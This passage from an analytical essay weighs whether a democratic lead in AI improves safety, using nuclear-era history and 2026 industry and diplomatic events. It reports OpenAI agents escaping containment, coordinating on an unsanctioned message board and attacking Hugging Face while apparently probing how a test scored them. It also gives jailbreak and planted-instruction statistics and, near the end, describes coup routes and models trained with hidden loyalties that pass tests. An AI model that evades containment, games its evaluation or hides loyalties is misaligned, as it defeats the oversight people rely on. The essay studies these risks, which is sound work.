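Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantage was that the Americans didn't know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

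Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even if the Americans had handled it better. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country, partly because they could have revealed targets for American bombers. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed threatening to Moscow. Disputes over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey and the discovery of Soviet spies were also worsening relations.

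The size of the American lead also made agreement harder. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and many officials thought the United States could stay ahead in any arms race. Baruch and his advisers therefore preferred no deal to a large concession. By mid-1946, both the administration and the Soviet Union were negotiating only for propaganda.

The United States failed to reach a nuclear deal with the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, which fits poorly with Anthropic's view that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been easier if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength, because each could then have given up the same things. Aschenbrenner could reply that his plan depends on the rival concluding that it has lost, whereas Stalin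 expected to catch up. That is a fair reply, but it implies that even a four-year monopoly was too short to convince a rival that it had lost, and nobody expects an American lead in AI models to last that long without an intelligence explosion.

The American planners also relied on a technical solution that did not exist. They hoped to "denature" uranium and plutonium so that power stations could use them but bomb makers could not without a lot of work. Other scientists criticised the idea at once, and nobody has made it work well enough. Governments would take a similar risk if they signed an AI agreement that relied on unproven monitoring features in chips.

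### Calls for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Several air force generals favoured attacking first. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though known for his pacifism, also wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

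Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because Americans were tired of war. Gentile adds that striking first went against a powerful American ideal, so leaders who favoured it often said so only cryptically. An attack might also have failed. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

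The Americans' mistaken confidence in their lead may also have helped keep the peace. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, credible evidence that the Soviet programme was making rapid progress could have rallied support for a war. Learning that a race is close is also dangerous in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because states then take fewer precautions.

In the 1940s, the calls for preventive war came from the leading country, the United States, which feared losing its advantage, whereas most warnings about preventive attacks in the AI debate concern a follower that fears domination. If American officials came to believe that a lead in AI was decisive and about to end, they might also be tempted to sabotage Chinese data centres. American restraint in the 1940s is only weak evidence that they would resist, because it was due largely to a shortage of bombs and targets.

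### How the monopoly ended

In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Their estimate was much closer to the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949, than later official estimates were. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA's forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely, and they repeated this estimate five days before the test. Burr (2009), writing for the National Security Archive, found that they gave the same estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

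The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore and restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it, so the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a large programme. But in early 1947 a source in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that a factory there was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and this amount was enough for 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts trusted their estimate of the ore supply and discounted the calcium report, but the Soviet Union was mining lower-grade ore in the Urals that was good enough.

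According to Burr, spying also saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The Soviet Union could afford the work, too. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation that Soviet national income in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project.

Today's chip controls resemble the uranium controls in some ways. The Soviet Union was short of ore, as China is short of advanced chips, but it compensated with worse materials and stolen knowledge. An analyst who estimated China's progress only from its chip supply could make the CIA's mistake. An error of several years is unlikely because anyone can now test the models that Chinese companies release. Smaller errors about unreleased models are still possible, and they would matter with a lead of seven months.

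The United States did not become more careful after losing its nuclear monopoly. In April 1950 a government report, NSC 68, called for an enormous increase in military spending, and in 1952 the country tested the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Burr adds that the Soviet atomic bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. These events give some support to the fear of a close race, since both sides took greater risks once the gap had narrowed.

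### Atoms for Peace

In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world. The United States no longer had a monopoly on the bomb, but it still had the largest arsenal and a strong position in nuclear science. Countries that promised to use nuclear technology peacefully would get help with research reactors, fuel and training, and an international agency would oversee the arrangement. The speech is the model for O'Keefe's Chips for Peace.

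That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes it as much weaker than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. It developed safeguards, which are inspections and records of nuclear material meant to reveal whether a country is diverting any to weapons. It did not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous nuclear plants. Both superpowers were willing to join because the IAEA required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have.

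Many countries accepted the offer, and most used the training and equipment for medicine, research or electricity. But both could also help a country build a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from that reactor.

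Supplier countries then tightened their rules. American agreements on civil nuclear cooperation now require IAEA safeguards and forbid partners to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without permission, as the New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. A leading country can therefore use access to its technology to win safety promises, but it loses much of its influence once it has delivered the technology. This supports O'Keefe's caution about handing over chips and model files and is a reason to agree on inspections before delivery.

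O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. A coalition with a one-year lead in AI would have to design its inspections much faster. O'Keefe also notes that some people in poorer countries think the promised benefits fell short.

### Sharing locks and safety knowledge

In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. It was also fitting weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a bomb without the right code. It shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls, although it is hard to say how much the American information helped.

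A lock makes a weapon safer without making it more powerful, so the United States gave up little by sharing the idea. Alignment methods are harder to separate from capability, so RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. This would protect the American lead, but the United States would not be sharing the alignment methods that could do most to stop a Chinese lab from losing control of its AI.

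The United States also worked with China on the safety and security of civil nuclear power. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when this cooperation began, after relations improved in the 1970s, the United States led in every part of the field and China was eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to the nuclear security nonprofit NTI (2026), but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

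This history is consistent with the idea that a country shares safety knowledge more willingly when it is far ahead. But relations were also much better during the cooperative years, and that may have mattered more than the size of the lead. RAND concludes from the locks that experts who already know each other can cooperate more easily when a need arises. If so, the United States and China should not wait for one side to be far ahead before their AI safety researchers start talking.

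### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The American programme was large and advanced, although officials did not know how it compared with the Soviet one. They knew the country could do without it, because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and commanders could not rely on biological weapons to work predictably. Further research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

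The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The treaty bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

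Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The Chinese government might likewise not believe that an American AI company had stopped training more capable models unless the company let outsiders check. China could also make a promise and break it. But inspectors would find a huge data centre more easily than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like any other laboratory.

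Nixon's decision shows that a leading state can give up a dangerous technology without waiting for its rival. It is less useful as a precedent for slowing down AI, because his government thought the weapons added little to American power. The United States also gave up little by sharing information about locks, and under the Baruch Plan it would have kept its bombs until the last stage. Some proposals for using up a lead in AI would require the leading state to deliberately let a rival catch up in a technology it considers decisive, which the United States did not do in any of these cases.

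### Where AI differs

The United States held the lead in all these cases, and its main rival in most of them was the Soviet Union, so they are not independent tests. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how officials made decisions and putting less weight on the outcome. On that basis, the most useful evidence is that American leaders misjudged their lead twice, first by overestimating Germany and then by underestimating the Soviet Union.

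AI differs first in who controls it. The American government owned the Manhattan Project and the biological weapons programme, so a president could stop either with an order, but no president could simply order private AI companies to stop. Slowing them down would also hurt businesses that already use AI. Atomic energy had little commercial value in the late 1940s, which made it easier to propose international ownership.

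AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The Soviet Union still needed four years to make its own bomb, because it had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A thief who stole an AI model would need only enough chips to run it, so a lead in AI could disappear much faster than the atomic monopoly did.

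The other difference is that AI might cause a catastrophe without anyone choosing to use it as a weapon. A nuclear bomb can go off by accident, but it does not pursue goals or resist the people guarding it. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a closer comparison, because the Soviet programme killed the country's own citizens. A government that expected its AI to escape control would have a selfish reason to slow down that Truman never had. But everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the evidence that people could lose control of AI is still largely theory and much smaller incidents. A leading state may therefore find this danger harder to believe in, even though it is the state's best reason to be careful.

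## What leading companies and governments have done with their lead in AI

American developers have been ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, so their conduct is the most direct evidence of what companies do with a lead in AI. Supporters of a democratic lead expect the leading companies to hold back a model or stop training when safety requires it, and their governments to regulate with less fear of being overtaken. In 2026 the leading companies did hold back several times, mostly for a few weeks. The American government kept its rules light, and President Trump gave staying ahead as a reason.

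### Holding back models and stopping training

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that defenders could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Two months later Amodei wrote that models like Mythos could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure, and that biological risks might soon follow.

A limited release protects people only while nobody else offers an equally capable model. Chinese companies apparently did not offer one, since even Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the leading American models at hacking. Defenders therefore had a head start of about three months over anyone who relied on a Chinese model. If Chinese labs had been level with Anthropic in April, holding Mythos back would have cost Anthropic sales and protected almost nobody. The Mythos release is the best example so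 far of a lead improving safety. However, Anthropic also needed to be ahead of OpenAI and Google, because either could have ended the head start by selling a similar model.

The limited release reduced the risk of misuse, but it gave alignment researchers no extra time because Anthropic could still build more capable models. OpenAI came closer to giving researchers that time. According to Axios, it announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

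Both pauses followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They show that a leading developer will pause after a visible failure, but supporters of a lead hope for more than that. The two pauses add up to less than four weeks, or about an eighth of a seven-month lead, and the August one stopped only part of the training. A company with no lead might have paused for that long after such a failure.

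### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei proposed making delays deliberate and extending them to the whole industry. He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outsiders checking that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
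2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step would use up part of democracies' lead, because American companies would slow down while Chinese labs carried on. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

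He did not want to slow down in 2023 because, he says, the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. He wants to slow down now because he considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He considers this urgent because within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

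If he is right, the timing of a lead matters as much as its length. Extra time does little for alignment before models are worth studying and comes too late once they can escape control.

Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the proposal comes from the head of the winning company. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei gives too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became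 powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Karpf's objection is about who should decide, and the companies partly accept it. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that democratic governments, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. Both companies have therefore asked the government to set limits that neither wants to set for the industry on its own.

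### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

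The six-week delay was a precaution, unlike OpenAI's pauses, and is the closest example yet of using a lead for safety in the way Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and seven months ahead of China, the delay would use up nearly half of the first lead and a fifth of the second. The domestic lead is therefore the tighter limit on delay, and export controls on China would not lengthen it.

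Anthropic's six-week delay of one pretraining run may gain the world very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports an estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from the group's modeling of how AI progress would unfold under different policies. The effect is so small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, so its staff can still improve methods and existing models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

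Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. This limits the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion, so it has a larger effect in the group's model. If Anthropic kept the rule throughout a rapid takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The estimated delays are all medians of very wide ranges.

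The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later the danger arrives, not what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. Better protection for the model weights could help far more than a few days' delay, because one theft could erase most of the lead. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of its researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could matter more than the delay if the company keeps them there.

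Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks a lead is useful mainly for starting negotiations, because no achievable lead would give safety work enough time on its own.

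### The leader's influence on its competitors

Amodei gives another reason being ahead could help, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a safety practice is workable, and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

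Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic leads its competitors into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". He points out that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei grants.

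The spread of embedded evaluators gives Amodei's argument some support. In September Anthropic promised to admit them, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. But the Hugging Face break-in and the pressure that followed could also explain OpenAI's decision. Evaluators also slow a company down very little, and nobody has yet shown that competitors will copy a practice that slows them as much as delaying a training run.

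### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was months ahead of every Chinese lab, yet it failed to contain its agents during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scoring them. According to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage.

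Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a shortage of time is a poor explanation for the failure, because the company had been warned and had a lead over China about as long as the delay that Aschenbrenner wants developers to have time for.

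Supporters of a longer lead could answer that OpenAI hurried because a six-month lead is too short. This is true only if its executives were worried about Chinese labs rather than Anthropic and Google. Amodei himself blames commercial incentives for making the risks worse. He also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, so the problem is not confined to one careless developer.

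### Governments that put winning first

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats the lead mainly as something to protect and extend. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that the plan includes a section on removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and that it cautions against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The plan addresses some risks from AI, but it says too many international efforts have called for burdensome rules.

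Other democracies also began to give AI safety less prominence. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was also told to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Both institutes still test models, so they have changed less than their new names imply.

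Kraus gives several reasons for this shift, including the change of president, lobbying and competition with China. A Trump donor called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 "AI's Sputnik moment". This reaction fits Anthropic's argument that a close rival makes governments reluctant to regulate.

In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, after the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that the costs of complying could kill the company. France wanted European companies to be able to compete with the American companies that were ahead. An American lead can therefore make governments in allied democracies less willing to regulate, because they are behind.

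How the United States uses its influence over other countries has also changed with its president. Under President Biden, it promoted safety. The G7's code drew heavily on promises that American companies had made to the White House, and 193 countries, including China, supported an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. Under Trump, the government lobbied against enforcing the EU's AI Act. American companies were ahead under both presidents. The argument that a lead lets democracies set safety standards depends on a government that wants those standards, which can change with an election.

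On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", provided the country did not lose its edge.

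Anthropic expects a comfortable lead to remove lawmakers' fear of regulating. Trump's answer suggests that someone who values the lead for its own sake may instead see being ahead as a reason to keep going, and a longer lead as more to lose. It is also hard to tell from his position how large a lead would be enough, since he did not say at what point the country could slow down.

The government took limited action on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators, independent board oversight and other layers of control, and mentions possible future laws. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking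 responsibility. The accord endorses part of the first step in Amodei's plan. He wants the government to be able to block a training run or release that puts the public at unacceptable risk, but the accord does not give it that power.

### Safety practice in the United States and China

A democratic lead could improve safety even if American leaders do not slow down, provided American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones that would otherwise lead. The available measurements mostly suggest that they are, but the figures date from 2025 and models have changed a lot since.

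CAISI tested several DeepSeek models that September. When it used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but bias in the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

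In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by Tegmark, compared seven companies in its AI Safety Index. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), did not, and neither did Meta or xAI. No company scored higher than a C+ overall.

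| Practice | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with malicious requests after a jailbreak, 2025 | 8% | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) |
| Reported substantial tests for dangerous abilities, 2025 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Best models available to download | Rarely | Often, though some companies now keep them private |
| Government assessment before public release | No general federal requirement | Required for public generative AI services |

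Publishing a model's weights makes the other differences more serious, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot take it back. When a Chinese lab publishes a model that matches one an American company has held back, holding it back no longer provides protection. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the best downloadable models are on average four months behind the best closed ones, so a company that restricts a dangerous model can typically expect the benefit to last a few months. But outside researchers can examine a published model much more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website.

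China's rules complicate the comparison because they are stricter than American federal law in some respects. Besides the security assessments that Abiri describes, Chinese regulators have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. That month, a Chinese standards body also published the second version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of control among the risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had promised to test their models for safety and to be more open about them. Like the White House accord, these promises are voluntary, and CAISI's results from nine months later suggest that DeepSeek still had much to improve on safety.

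The effect of a longer American lead may also depend on why the Chinese companies did worse. If they give less attention to safety because they are behind and short of chips, a longer lead could make them more careless, as in the race models where the follower takes more risks. If they do so because their government cares more about political content than about catastrophic misuse, the size of the lead may make little difference. Meta's poor showing is weak evidence for the first explanation, since Meta is American and was also behind the leaders. But seven companies are too few to settle the question, and the three that did best may just have had more staff working on safety.

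### Bargaining with China

A lead is also supposed to give democracies bargaining power, but the first response to Amodei's plan for an AI slowdown was hostile. His essay had asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and to stop smuggling and remote access to chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony" in AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open models.

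Xiang points out that the plan's third step asks China to help slow AI down, while the export controls are meant to ensure that China is behind when it does so. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is another way of protecting the American lead. Amodei would answer that without the controls, democracies could not risk slowing down at all. Both may be right, in which case the controls make it less risky for the United States to slow down but also make Chinese cooperation harder to get.

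Despite the hostility, less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

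In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

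These results are modest and hard to trace to the American lead. Each government has its own reasons to want a hotline and to keep machines from starting a war, whichever has the better models. Biden and Xi had already agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions. The results are also far from the bargain that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe. China has not publicly accepted limits on training frontier models or inspections of its data centres, and the United States has not publicly offered it a share of the benefits in return.

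China, which is behind the United States in AI, was the one asking for more caution. At the September summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xi risked little by saying this, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But the leading government cannot use its lead to win safety concessions that it does not ask for.

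The talks are also evidence against critics who expect the pursuit of a lead to rule out cooperation, because China agreed to both measures while American export controls were in force. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Progress on verification would be a better test of cooperation than another summit statement, because both countries would have to reveal something they would rather keep secret.

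### Evaluators, courts and the press

Democracies may have a safety advantage whether or not they lead in AI, because outsiders can find out what their AI companies are doing and object to it. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR published its investigation, and The New York Times reported on the warnings inside OpenAI. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Companies also have to disclose some information to raise money. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports.

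Embedded evaluators could reveal problems sooner. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies granted this access voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require it, and Lifland agrees, though he thinks the plan as a whole does too little.

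Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because it does not give companies the right incentives. A court can make a company pay after an accident, but no payment could make up for a permanent loss of control.

Chinese companies face less scrutiny of this kind because the Communist Party controls the courts and the press. A Chinese lab that had a similar accident might be ordered to keep quiet about it, as Soviet officials kept quiet about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. However, China's government can stop a company from releasing a model without first winning a lawsuit. Democracies therefore have a greater advantage in exposing mistakes than in preventing them. The American institutions did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, but they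 made it much harder for OpenAI and its competitors to ignore.

This kind of openness would make American AI safer even if American companies were six months behind, but it would protect the world less, because METR and California's courts have little power over a Chinese developer. The most capable models get outside scrutiny only while the companies that build them are in countries that allow it. This may be a better reason to want a democratic lead than the hope that leaders will slow down, and it requires only a small lead. It is also a reason for governments not to hide frontier projects to win, since secrecy would remove the scrutiny that makes the lead worth having.

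### Why a lead of months cannot settle the question

No country has held a lead of years in frontier AI, so nobody has seen what a company or government would do with one. The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, when rivals were months behind. Amodei might expect delays to grow with the lead, because companies could wait longer without being overtaken, but in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a longer lead makes the leader less willing to wait. The few short pauses so far are consistent with both predictions.

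The size of the lead also doesn't explain when the restraint began. At its longest, the lead was within the range that Anthropic wants, but the pauses and delays came in the second half of 2026, when it was shorter. By then there was more evidence of danger, as AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents had attacked a real company. Developers seem to have slowed down more because of fear than because of the lead, though the lead may have made it easier for them to act on that fear.

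Anthropic's shareholders may soon provide more evidence. The company announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and Amodei says it will wait longer if security or alignment requires it. If a competitor releases a better model before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep that promise without the lead that made it practical.

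## Whether a lead would concentrate power inside democracies

METR, journalists and California's lawyers could expose OpenAI's failures because nobody in the United States has enough power to silence them. An overwhelming lead in AI might give somebody that power, and a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over the country. The case for a democratic lead depends on the leading country staying democratic, but its supporters mostly worry about foreign dictators.

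### How a small group could seize power

Amodei fears that AI will free autocrats from relying on other people's cooperation. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI more capable than people could also let a small group try to take over an established democracy without that cooperation.

One way AI could concentrate power is by replacing the people a coup would need. A president who lost an election and wanted to stay in office would need soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the government and engineers to maintain its computers. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all these jobs, and the president could insist on systems that obeyed nobody else. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 take part is 0.6 percent. If AI replaces 90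 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all take part is 60 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence one another, but replacing people with AI would leave fewer who could stop a coup by refusing.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The people in charge of training a model might teach it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If the armed forces installed it in their weapons, it could turn against the government long afterwards. A model that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

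A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. They could put thousands of copies to work on hacking, persuasion, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had weaker systems.

The risk of a coup depends on how far the plotters' AI is ahead of their fellow citizens'. A two-year American lead over China would not make a coup much easier if Congress, the courts and competing companies all had AI as good as the president's. But using a lead for safety can create a gap within the country. If every American company held back its newest model for six months, a few insiders at each one would have a system during that time that nobody outside could use. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would not stop an insider from using that model to plan a takeover.

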